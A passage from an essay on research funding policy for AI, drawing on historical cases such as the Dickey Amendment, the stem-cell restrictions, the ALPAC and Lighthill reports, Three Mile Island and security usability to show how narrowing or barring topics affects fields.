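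A government AI programme is far smaller than OSRD, and its results are mostly papers and tests, which other countries can use at once. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, another paper by Gross and Sampat, warns against generalising too far from the war. The effect of gathering people in one place is the most likely to carry over. In 2026 members of the team behind the UK's Alignment Project left to found Resolution, which soon won a private grant several times the size of the programme they had run. This is a single case, but it resembles what happened around the wartime laboratories, and it strengthened a topic the government had already chosen.

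Early arrangements can also fix which institutions do the research. Towards the end of the war, Senator Harley Kilgore and Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, both wanted a single research agency. Kilgore wanted it to spread money across regions and universities and direct research at social and economic problems, while Bush wanted it to support basic science and leave the choices to scientists. Congress argued for five years before creating the National Science Foundation in 1950. By then, many of OSRD's remaining contracts had gone to the navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the NIH, which ruled out a single agency. A government that temporarily places its AI economists in a finance ministry could find them just as hard to move.

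### How long a neglected topic takes to recover

In an example with invented growth rates, two topics start with 20 researchers each. The first is funded and grows by 15 per cent a year, while the second shrinks by 10 per cent a year. After eight years, the first has about 61 researchers and the second about 9. A topic can shrink like this because a legislature turns against it, as happened to American research on firearms, or because no programme includes it. If the government then funds the second topic and it also grows by 15 per cent a year, it needs another 14 years to reach 61.

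With ln for the natural logarithm, the recovery time is

8 × [1 + ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln(1.15)] ≈ 8 × 1.75 = 14 years.

Each year of neglect therefore takes about one and three-quarter years to make up. The topic needs one year to regain the growth it missed and about nine months to replace the people it lost. If the first topic keeps growing at the same rate, it will have about 435 researchers when the second reaches 61.

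The result changes a lot with the assumptions, especially about people who move in from nearby fields.

| Change during eight years of neglect | Researchers left | Growth afterwards | Years to reach 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fall a year | 13 | 15% a year | 11 |
| 10% fall a year | 9 | 15% a year | 14 |
| 20% fall a year | 3 | 15% a year | 21 |
| 10% fall a year | 9 | 30% a year | 7½ |
| 10% fall a year | 9 | 15% a year, plus 2 entrants | 9 |
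| 10% fall a year | 9 | 15% a year, plus 5 entrants | 6 |

If five researchers enter a year, the wait falls from 14 years to about 6. That takes about 30 people, who would need about $120 million in grants at Myers's estimate of $4 million each. They should need much less if they can keep using their existing methods. A funder who wants to know how dangerous it is to postpone a topic should therefore count the researchers who could move into it without much retraining. For persuasion, many psychologists and political scientists already run experiments on attitudes. Few people have experience controlling an untrustworthy AI model, although computer security specialists have some of the skills.

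Postponing a topic also loses data, which headcounts don't measure and later hiring can't recover. A team that starts in 2035 can't ask people in 2027 how often they confided in a chatbot, or randomly assign offices to a tool that every office already has. It will have tax records from 2027, but no accurate record of which firms were using AI that year unless somebody kept one. Because the technology changes every few months, these gaps may do more harm than the shortage of researchers. Collecting such data costs much less than a full research programme, so a funder who postpones a topic can still pay for a regular survey.

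### The case for concentrating early money

The same growth rates can also support a narrow programme. Suppose a team of 20 grows by 15 per cent a year, but a team of 4 shrinks by 10 per cent a year because it loses people faster than it can train them. After eight years, a funder who gives all 20 posts to one topic has about 61 researchers, while a funder who gives 4 posts to each of five topics has about 9 in total, fewer than 2 per topic. The first funder can then lend researchers to a second topic, but the other has few to spare.

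During the Second World War, OSRD concentrated its radar work in a central laboratory because radar was a complex system that was hard to divide among many contractors. MIT later claimed that five years there had advanced the field by 25 years. It was judging its own laboratory, but the claim isn't absurd. The country had few people with direct experience, and Gross and Sampat note that academic physicists led most of the major programmes. Enough money, in one place and for an urgent purpose, can evidently move scientists a long way from their old subjects. But the war was part of their motivation, and an agency offering a three-year contract in peacetime can't count on that.

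Concentrating money on one topic can also help others. In medicine, about half the patents resulting from extra NIH money are for diseases other than the intended one, according to Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*. A cyber team's software for running thousands of conversations with a model might serve a persuasion experiment with few changes. Teams that start later can borrow methods like these and avoid the mistakes of earlier teams.

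This depends on whether small teams do decline. Four economists working alone in an agency of programmers might, but sharing students and seminars with a university department might prevent it. Latecomers also need established researchers to let them in. Myers describes work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues showing that researchers from neighbouring fields moved into a field after one of its scientists died prematurely. One explanation is that there were fewer gatekeepers. A funder can partly reproduce this effect by changing the reviewers.

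AI tools may also make it easier to change fields. A psychologist with a good coding model can build her own experiment without hiring an engineer, and a computer scientist can ask a model to criticise a trial design. The two studies of novices in biology offer some indirect evidence, since AI clearly helped with computer tasks but made no significant difference to how many people completed the core laboratory tasks. An experienced scientist who changes subject may get more out of the same tools than these beginners did.

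If that pattern holds for research careers, AI will mainly help people move into work they can do on a computer. It will do less for the economists, who are waiting for employers and a tax authority to agree to share records. People working on the topic that got the early money can use the tools too, so both topics could speed up and the gap between them could stay as wide as before. Researchers could test whether AI makes it easier to switch topics by calculating the pivot penalty separately for papers from before and after these tools came into wide use. A smaller penalty in the later papers, particularly for moves to distant topics, would make it safer for a funder to start narrow and widen the programme later.

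## When funders barred or cut off a topic

A programme that starts narrow only postpones its other topics, but governments have also told researchers to stop work on a topic, either by restricting it by law or by withdrawing money after a critical review. Six well-known cases, five American and one British, show how researchers reacted. In several, they gave up more than the official text required.

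### Firearm research after 1996

By the 1990s, American researchers were finding correlations between access to guns and gun violence. The National Rifle Association, a gun owners' lobby, pressed Congress to act, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal Spending Bill Contains Money for Gun-Related Research* (2019). Congress responded with the Dickey Amendment, a clause in the 1996 spending law that barred the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

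The clause barred advocacy and left research legal. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million a year, exactly what the agency had been spending on gun research, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Omnibus Federal Spending Bill Explicitly OKs Gun Research* (2018). An official could see that the clause permitted research and still take the cut as an order to stop it.

The CDC later said it understood the clause to bar political action and other activities designed to affect particular gun laws, a reading quoted on Gun Owners of America's campaign page *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research*. That reading would allow a study of how families store guns. It is less clear whether it would allow a study showing that a licensing law saves lives, because the finding supports the law whatever the researcher intended. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues say in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in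 Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that CDC officials and researchers became unsure what they could study.

The CDC mostly stayed away from controversial subjects. Daniel Webster, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in MPR News' *Proposed budget allows CDC to study gun violence, researchers skeptical* (2018) that the agency would look at subjects such as mediating disputes between gangs, but not at other kinds of solution. Even specialists came to describe the clause as a ban on research, which it was not. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (2016), by the emergency doctors Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, called it a 19-year-old "prohibition" on CDC funding for research on firearm injury.

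The best-known measurement of the shortfall comes from Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*. They took 30 leading causes of death in the US and used each cause's death rate to predict its federal research funding from 2004 to 2015. In simplified form, they fitted the line

log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

and measured how far each cause lay from it. For gun violence, the line predicted $1.4 billion, and the actual figure was $22 million, or 1.6 per cent. A similar line for publications predicted 38,897 and there were 1,738, or 4.5 per cent.

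These figures measure how neglected gun violence research was, but they can't isolate the effect of the Dickey Amendment, because Stark and Shah had no data from before 1996. Research on falls received even less money relative to the deaths they caused, though no law discouraged it. Injury research is underfunded in general, so some of the gap would probably have existed without the amendment. But gun violence did receive less than road accidents or poisoning, which are closer comparisons than cancer.

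Studies that look at the years before and after 1996 also find a loss, but they differ on whether research fell or only grew more slowly than expected. Everytown for Gun Safety's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) reports that articles on gun violence fell by 64 per cent after the clause and recovered in 2013 and 2014, after the Sandy Hook school shooting. Everytown supported the research and campaigns for gun control. Ladapo and colleagues compared articles on firearms and young people with articles on other causes of death. Stark and Shah describe that study's result as a smaller increase than expected between 1991 and 2010.

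The NIH's experience suggests that the cut to the CDC's budget, and not only the wording of the restriction, did much to deter firearm research. In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to other health agencies, including the NIH, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*. Yet The Trace (2016), a news site that covers guns, found that NIH grants for firearm research were increasing. The NIH's budget law had much the same wording as the CDC's, but Congress had not cut the NIH's budget by the exact sum it spent on the subject, as it had the CDC's. The comparison is rough because Sandy Hook also changed the politics in those years.

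In March 2018, an explanatory statement accompanying the spending bill clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. The clause itself stayed, as PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line* noted, and Webster was "not particularly optimistic that anything will change". In December 2019, Congress agreed to fund research on the subject. The CDC gave more than $8 million to 18 projects in 2020, according to America's 1st Freedom's *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency’s Past Anti-gun Advocacy*. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* reports that from 2020 to 2022, the NIH awarded about $33.5 million a year for research on preventing firearm injuries and the CDC about $16.3 million.

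Stark and Shah's $22 million is about $1.8 million a year, so funding seems to have risen more than twentyfold. That ratio is rough because the studies searched for grants in different ways. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* found no federal grants for firearm research from 2010 to 2014, although other counts found some. The increase is still too large for differences in search terms to explain. But the figures end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the recovery survived the federal grant cuts of 2025.

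Supporters of the restriction have a serious argument, because a legislature is entitled to refuse to pay for one side of a political campaign. Gun Owners of America believes that without the restriction the CDC and NIH would produce biased research for campaigners to use. America's 1st Freedom, a gun-rights magazine, complained that some of the 2020 grants went to people with a history of advocacy. These are reasons to bar advocacy and choose reviewers carefully, but they do not explain why Congress removed money equal to the whole research budget, including money for any research gun owners might have found useful.

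### Stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, and obtaining them meant destroying embryos. An earlier law, also named partly after Jay Dickey, barred federal money for research that created or destroyed human embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells, but not on new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund any of this research.

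The policy was stricter than scientists had hoped and looser than some had feared. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that it also opened the first clear route to federal funding for the field. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them less useful for medicine. A team that wanted to use newer lines had to find other money and keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded.

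Some researchers cut back. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field," in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, and complained of the time it took. Others turned to adult or animal stem cells, where they could use much of what they already knew, which made switching easier. Universities with rich donors built separate laboratories. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and within two years it had about $50 million in donations.

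To estimate what American scientists would have done without the policy, Furman and colleagues compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both discoveries date from 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but RNA interference faced no special restriction. The researchers took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and 51 core papers on RNA interference, then counted the later papers that cited each set, separating those by American authors from the rest. If American work fell behind other countries' work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

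The numbers in this simplified example are invented. Suppose American authors wrote one citing paper for every foreign one in both fields before 2001, and that the ratio afterwards was 0.5 for stem cells and 0.8 for RNA interference. The fall to 0.8 reflects the general growth of science abroad, so 0.8 is also the expected ratio for stem cells. American stem-cell work is therefore at 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, of its expected level, a shortfall of 37.5 per cent.

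The actual lag was about that size. Furman and colleagues put it at 35 to 40 per cent overall, but it changed a lot over time.

| Period | American stem-cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No detectable difference |

Output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions had still not fully caught up by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. The restriction on federal money therefore hurt most where researchers had no rich donor or foreign partner to turn to.

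The policy can hardly have caused the drop of half in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes at least six months to reach publication. They attribute the drop to uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election, when nobody knew whether federal money would come at all. If they are right, researchers held back before any restriction existed. Another possible explanation is that foreign laboratories were already pulling ahead for other reasons, which the calculation would then count as an effect of the policy. Scientists abroad wrote a larger share of the core papers on stem cells than of those on RNA interference. Furman and colleagues reply that, before 2001, the American share of citing papers was similar in the two fields.

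A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), instead found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Americans contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that it counted up to 2010. That was the same as their share in RNA interference and slightly above their share in other stem-cell research.

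The two studies mostly measure different periods. Scientists published only 42 of those 1,847 papers in the first five years after the discovery, so a total up to 2010 barely reflects the early lag. Furman and colleagues look closely at the first years, but also find that the gap had closed by 2007. Together, the studies suggest a delay of several years and little lasting loss of output.

Vakili and colleagues also show that American states provided $250 million for this research in 2007. Publications rose steeply in states that started funding it in 2005 or 2006 and fell in states that never did. Nearly 30 per cent of American papers had a foreign co-author, usually from a country with looser rules. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the restriction had increased total funding by provoking others to contribute. That could be true of stem cells, which promised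 cures and possibly profits, but false of most other subjects.

President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new cell lines that December. By then the measured lag had disappeared, so lifting the restriction cannot explain the recovery.

### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

In the other early cases, an expert review led to the cuts. During the 1950s and early 1960s, the US government paid for research on using computers to translate text, especially Russian. By 1964, the sponsors were worried about the lack of progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), compared the available systems with human translators. The committee found the machines slower, less accurate and twice as expensive, and saw no immediate or predictable prospect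 of useful machine translation.

ALPAC only gave advice, so it could not bar anything. Some of its advice was positive, including a recommendation to work on tools to help human translators. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, quotes a researcher who went back to the report and found a more positive message about the wider study of language with computers. Almost everyone had remembered only the part about translation.

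The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*. It also gave the subject a bad name, so that an interest in it was "something to keep quiet about". That could deter even scientists who had never held a government grant. But in another history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins says that most funding ended for a decade. The shorter period fits his account of a revival in the 1980s, with new methods and the first working systems in larger numbers, though the end of the downturn is hard to date precisely because some work continued throughout.

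It is also unclear how much of the loss the report caused. The sponsors commissioned it because they were already disappointed, and they might have cut the money without it. The report may only have given officials a respectable reason for cuts they already wanted to make, though a favourable one might have saved the programme.

The government's decision to stop buying translation systems was reasonable on the evidence available in 1966. It wanted readable translations at a good price, and human translators could provide them. Another ten years of the same grants might have achieved little, because later systems learned from large collections of translated text and needed far more computing power than anyone then had. But poor products are weak evidence against basic research, which takes longer to produce results. ALPAC seems to have understood this better than the people who acted on its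 report. A modest grant programme would have kept a few teams together at little cost and let them try other methods.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

The British case began similarly. The Science Research Council, then the main funder of university science in Britain, had to decide on requests to fund artificial intelligence. In 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician who had never worked in the field. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and conversation.

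He divided the field into three areas. He approved of much of the work in two of them, practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain and mind. He dismissed the third, which was supposed to connect the other two and included attempts to build general-purpose robots. He admired one language program in that area but did not take it as evidence that the rest would succeed.

Lighthill's report barred nothing, and the council published it in 1973 together with replies. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) cites several of them. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too fast. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. In a 1974 journal review of the volume, the American computer scientist John McCarthy objected that anyone who took Lighthill's three categories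 seriously would lose touch with most AI researchers.

Many accounts blame the report for the "AI winter" that followed, when British AI research slowed dramatically. But Agar found in the archives that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report appeared to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes that steer as quite strong. If the council already wanted a negative answer, it might have cut the money even without the report. Agar also traces the report's criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, which suggests the report was partly a verdict on research without a customer as well as on AI.

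Local quarrels also mattered. AI researchers at Edinburgh got a lot of publicity and did little teaching, which annoyed other departments. In 1982 Lighthill, defending his own work, claimed that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". That same year, Needham and a colleague reviewed British AI and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that Edinburgh was short of both. Accounts of this episode and of ALPAC describe the loss in years of neglect more than in pounds or dollars, so a funder can't compare either loss with the stem-cell lag.

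Lighthill's conclusions were defensible in 1973. General-purpose robots had achieved little, and he correctly saw that the number of possibilities a program must search can grow faster than any improvement in computers. The council's procedure was much harder to defend. Lighthill later charged for 39 days' work, and his opinion strongly influenced a decision that affected careers for a decade. If the council wanted an independent view, it should not have hinted at the answer. It also should have had someone estimate what Britain would lose if Lighthill was wrong, because the research teams would take years to rebuild.

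### Political science in 2013

Senator Tom Coburn first proposed to end all political science funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most kinds of university research in the US. His proposal would have moved $7 million of the roughly $10 million to cancer research, according to The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013). He settled for a compromise amendment, which Congress passed in March 2013. It let the NSF fund a political science project only if the NSF's director certified it as "promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States". The director also had to publish the reason for each certificate, as The Monkey Cage's *Updated Text of the Coburn Amendment* (2013) shows.

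Those words could be read broadly or narrowly. A broad reading could include a study of why people vote, since it might help protect elections from foreign interference, and stable elections are good for business. One researcher told ScienceInsider, in *NSF Cedes Little Ground on Political Science Reviews* (2013), that the language seemed to allow a broad interpretation as long as the NSF was willing to explain itself. The agency kept its normal review process and trained reviewers to apply the new test as well.

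But researchers had to guess what the director would certify. John Gerring, a Boston University professor who was building a large historical database, said he had "no idea how my project will be affected", according to Boston University's *Congress Cuts Political Science Research Grants*. In July 2013 the NSF cancelled one of its two annual calls for political science grants at the last minute. Scientific American reported that the agency gave no reason and that many researchers blamed the amendment. The law did not require this, since the NSF could have run the call and certified the winners.

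Nobody seems to have measured the restriction's effect on publications, and it was probably too brief to have a clear one. It applied to money in a law that funded the government for the rest of fiscal year 2013, and Congress left it out of the next full spending law, in January 2014. The Dickey Amendment was also a clause in an annual spending law, but Congress renewed it every year.

### Misinformation research in 2025

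In April 2025 the NSF went further and ended grants that were already running. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation or disinformation "that could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans (Nextgov/FCW, *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). In the first few days the NSF cancelled about 430 grants worth around $328 million. Nextgov/FCW counted fewer than two dozen projects in a group that combined disinformation with election security and other topics, although misinformation got most of the attention. Many of the rest were about bringing women and minorities into science.

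The government's concern was reasonable, because taxpayers can fairly object to funding research on false claims if officials use it to press websites to remove legal speech. But nearly any study of how false claims spread "could be used" that way. For example, a tool that detects faked videos to protect voters from fraud could also help a censor find satire.

Other instructions were just as open-ended. The NSF said it was ending awards outside its priorities, "including but not limited to" those on diversity and misinformation, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). It also told staff to screen new proposals for topics that "may not be in alignment with agency priorities", Education Week (2025) reported. NSF's *Updates on priorities* includes "Is there a list of words I should be avoiding?" among its common questions.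 An American team that wanted to repeat the British persuasion experiments would have had good reason to ask this, because those experiments counted the false claims in AI conversations and could have been classed as misinformation research.

Scientists challenged the cancellations in court. Lakhani (2025) reported in *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation grants* that by September the dispute covered more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, and that a judge had declined to halt the cancellations while the case continued. The court thought it probably lacked jurisdiction over the grants already cancelled, and found that the scientists had not shown irreparable harm from future decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the cancellations were legal. But even if the scientists won two years later, teams that could not pay salaries in the meantime may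 already have lost their staff to other jobs.

It is too early to measure how the NSF's 2025 cuts affected the field, and the effect will be hard to isolate. The stem-cell studies had an unrestricted neighbouring subject to compare against, but the NSF cut many subjects at once, so researchers will struggle to find a fair comparison.

### Why vague wording deters

A simple calculation explains much of what the officials did. Suppose a study is worth $1 million to an agency, and there is a 5 per cent chance that legislators will call it a breach and cut the agency's budget by $50 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, so a careful official refuses the study even though it is almost certainly legal. In general, the official refuses whenever

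p × L > V

where p is the chance of a complaint that succeeds, L is the resulting loss and V is the value of the study. In this example, the official would approve the study only if p were below 2 per cent.

Vague wording raises p for a wide range of studies, including many that its drafters never meant to stop. Researchers make the same calculation earlier, when they choose what to propose, and their decisions leave no record. An agency can truthfully say that it has rejected no proposals on a topic when nobody has submitted any.

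Under the formula, a clarification may also not be enough. The 2018 statement on gun research reduced p, but officials still remembered how large L could be. They funded the research on a large scale once Congress provided money for it. Peter Kyle's statement that the UK's institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech" was similarly open-ended, though he did not attach a cut to it.

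The main rule of the stem-cell policy, by contrast, was precise. A laboratory could check whether its cells came from an approved line and plan accordingly. Once they knew the rule, researchers built separate laboratories or found partners abroad, and American output recovered. This supports the view that a clear restriction does less damage than a vague one of the same size. But stem-cell scientists could also turn to states and rich donors, and firearm researchers had much less of either, so clarity may explain only part of the difference.

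These cases say much less about how often narrowing a programme does harm. People remember them because something went wrong, or because the fight was loud. Funders close programmes and drop topics all the time, and few people write histories of a decision that worked. If funders narrowed 200 programmes and did lasting damage in 10, a historian who studied the 10 would find damage every time, although the true rate was 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

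The error can also go the other way. Doctors and campaigners complained on behalf of firearm researchers, and AI later succeeded so well that people asked who had held it up. If a topic lost its money in 1975 and never recovered, there may be no one left to point out the loss. To estimate the real rate, a research council could list every programme it closed or narrowed in, say, the 1990s, before checking what happened to any of them, then trace the researchers and their subjects over the next twenty years.

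## When human and social research came late or was kept apart

A topic can also go unstudied when nobody has barred it. In nuclear power and computer security, funders thought of safety research as engineering, and work on operators, users and incentives came years later. The law that created the US National Science Foundation allowed social science but did not name it. The Human Genome Project funded social research from the start, through a separate programme. Climate research has included social scientists for decades, but by one count they receive little of the funding.

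### Nuclear plants before and after Three Mile Island

American regulators had plenty of warning about nuclear control rooms. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission complained that control room design, staffing and operator training were getting too little attention. Sandia Laboratory found faults in the safety panels of the Zion plant in 1975, and the power industry's own research institute criticised five typical control rooms in 1976. A 1977 review of 18 control rooms, done for the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was just as negative. *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988) lists these warnings in a review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It explains that so little came of them because engineers had carried over practices that worked well in coal and oil plants and assumed they would work in nuclear plants too.

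On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, so the staff relied on the water level in a connected vessel, the pressurizer. That level was rising, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core partly melted.

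The accident did no detectable harm to anyone's health, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. But the reactor never ran again, and public distrust of nuclear power grew. Crews finished removing the fuel in 1990 and processing the contaminated water in 1993.

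A shortage of research can explain only part of this, because the reviews of the 1970s had already found the problem. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a report by the US government's audit office, concluded that the regulator had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. More studies might have made little difference in an agency where nobody was responsible for acting on them. The National Research Council's panel later separated gaps in knowledge from failures to use existing knowledge from other fields, and a funder should make the same distinction before paying for new work.

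After the accident, the regulator's spending on human factors (the study of how people work with machines and procedures) rose quickly.

| Year | Regulator's spending on human-factors research |
|---|---|
| 1977 | $340,000 |
| 1978 | $345,000 |
| 1979 | $1 million |
| 1981 | $4 million |
| 1982 | $5.5 million |
| 1986 | None, apart from work on human reliability |
| After 1995, as planned in 1993 | About $6 million a year |

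At its peak in 1982, this was only 2.2 per cent of the regulator's research budget. In 1983 the regulator published a long-range plan that covered training, procedures, computers, and the effect of management on safety, but it ended the programme two years later.

Accounts of the reasons differ. The panel heard about general spending cuts, managers who doubted the value of the work, and disappointment with its usefulness to regulators. Some executives also believed that the industry had solved its main human-factors problems within five years of the accident. Themis Speis, a senior research official, mentioned only budget limits and the completion of several projects in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993) briefing. Both accounts may be true, but completing some projects is a weak reason to leave a field. The panel thought research on people should be as permanent a part of nuclear safety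 as research on materials, partly because each new system would bring new problems.

The agency's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, objected at once. They wanted $2–3 million a year for the subject and argued that industry could do much of the research but the regulator had to lead. In December 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a study of what research was needed, and in 1987 it restarted the programme. Speis said it did so because the National Research Council had recommended it and because human errors kept turning up in reports of safety events.

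In the 1988 review, which the commissioners had ordered, the panel asked for, among other things, a public commitment to behavioural and social science, a senior programme head, behavioural scientists as peer reviewers, and access for researchers to simulators and experienced operators. The panel also warned against dropping long projects whenever urgent requests arrived, because in research "continuity is as important as level of expenditure". Its agenda extended beyond the control room to shift schedules, company management and the effects of regulation.

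The regulator followed most of this advice. But *NRC Human Performance Plan* (Travers, 1998) reports that the regulator's 1989 plan covered every area on the panel's agenda except the regulatory environment, which included how regulators' actions affect safety and how much the industry should regulate itself. Travers gives no reason for the omission. An agency has a motive not to fund research that may find fault with it, and an AI institute could be just as reluctant to fund a study of whether its own tests give the public false confidence.

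By 1993 the human-factors branch had ten project managers and 51 projects, and requests from the agency's regulatory offices drove all of them. These requests probably helped protect the budget, since colleagues wanted the results, but they also pulled the work towards short-term problems, as the panel had feared. When managers ranked the agency's activities in 1998, current issues came first and longer-term ones last. The planned $6 million was also worth only about $4 million in 1982 dollars.

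Some of the research disappointed even its supporters. The agency had tried to rate the quality of a plant's management with a number that risk analysts could use, but Speis told the commissioners that this work had reached an "impasse" because it took too many resources. At the same meeting, Commissioner Forrest Remick asked whether the agency hadn't been studying the effects of eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts for a decade, and the head of the branch agreed that the work had been going on for some time. An official in 1985 had some grounds to doubt the value of human-factors research, but this was a better reason to change the projects than to close the programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still lists research on human performance among its activities.

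### Computer security and the people who use it

Military funders set the goals of early computer security research. In the 1970s the US Air Force paid for research on how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer. One result was a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the non-profit MITRE Corporation. Its two best-known rules are that nobody may read a file above their clearance, and that a program handling secret files may not write to less secret ones.

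These rules prevent leaks but do much less to stop a bank clerk from changing a balance he is allowed to see. David Clark and David Wilson made this objection in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), arguing that businesses care most about preventing fraud and error. The armed forces had sensibly bought research for their own needs, but researchers elsewhere adopted a definition of security that suited the military.

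Most early work on computer security also overlooked the ordinary user. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder did include "psychological acceptability" among eight design principles, meaning that people should find a protection easy to use correctly. But it was far less common to test whether people found protections easy to use correctly.

Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar tested whether people could use PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email. They believed that user errors caused or contributed to most security failures, and suspected that an attractive interface would not be enough to prevent them. The 12 participants were comfortable with email but new to security (Kafura, 2009, *Usability Studies*). They had to send sensitive political campaign information to five other people by encrypted email. Most could not sign and encrypt a message within the 90 minutes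 allowed (Whitten and Tygar, 1999, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*).

Four of the 12 participants succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Much of the trouble came from public-key encryption itself. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. People who did not understand this could make serious mistakes without noticing.

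With a sample of only 12, the success rate among similar people could be anywhere between about 10 and 65 per cent. Even 65 per cent would be a poor result for software meant to keep secrets, so the experiment was large enough for its purpose. A test of whether most beginners fail with a product may need only a dozen people, fewer than a trial that compares two low success rates. This experiment covered only one program and does not show how trained staff would manage after a month of practice.

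The fault was much easier to find than to fix. In 2006 Sheng and colleagues ran a pilot study of a later version, PGP 9, and found that people still struggled. Automating the work was more effective. By April 2016 WhatsApp was encrypting messages for more than a billion people, none of whom had to exchange a key by hand. Usability research wasn't the only reason for that change, but it had helped to show how hard encryption was when users had to manage it themselves.

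### Who pays when security fails

In 2001, *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, argued that insecurity is due at least as much to "perverse incentives" as to technical weakness. A company may know how to make its systems safer but have no reason to do it, a problem that better interfaces would not have solved.

*Economics and Security Resource Page* says that banks suffered less cash machine fraud in countries where customers had strong rights, because those banks could not brush complaints aside and so took more care. In an invented case, fraud costs £10 million a year and a new £3 million control would halve it. A bank that bears all the losses would buy the control because it saves £5 million, but a bank that can make its customers bear 60 per cent of them would not, because it saves only £2 million.

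The comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of incentives, since countries also differ in their criminals and cash machines. Anderson had not measured how much incentives contribute to insecurity either, so "at least as much" is a judgement. It was still useful, because a funder who believed it would stop assuming that every breach calls for better cryptography, and would sometimes pay for research on who bears the loss.

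*Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) traces the subject back to 1991, when the National Research Council wrote about the US defence department's worry that the market for security was not working. Ten years passed before the subject had a name. Anderson worked with the economist Hal Varian during sabbatical visits to Berkeley, and they held the first workshop in June 2002. By 2012 the field had more than 100 active researchers.

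This case is encouraging for a funder who has left economics out. A few visits and a workshop were enough to start a correction, even though early choices can steer a field for decades. Neither side needed new equipment, which probably helped. Economists could apply familiar ideas about hidden information to software, using examples from engineers.

### Social science at the National Science Foundation

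When Congress created the NSF in 1950, it directed the agency to support research in the "mathematical, physical, medical, biological, engineering, and other sciences". Social science was not named, so officials could fund it as one of the "other sciences" but did not have to. They began cautiously in the mid-1950s under the sociologist Harry Alpert, funding the social research that most resembled natural science.

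Congress added the social sciences to the NSF's governing law in 1968. In 1991, 41 years after its founding, the NSF gave them full recognition with a separate directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. Recognition brought only limited security. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed deep cuts to social science, which led scholarly societies to found a lobbying group, the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA). In 2013 the Coburn amendment singled out political science.

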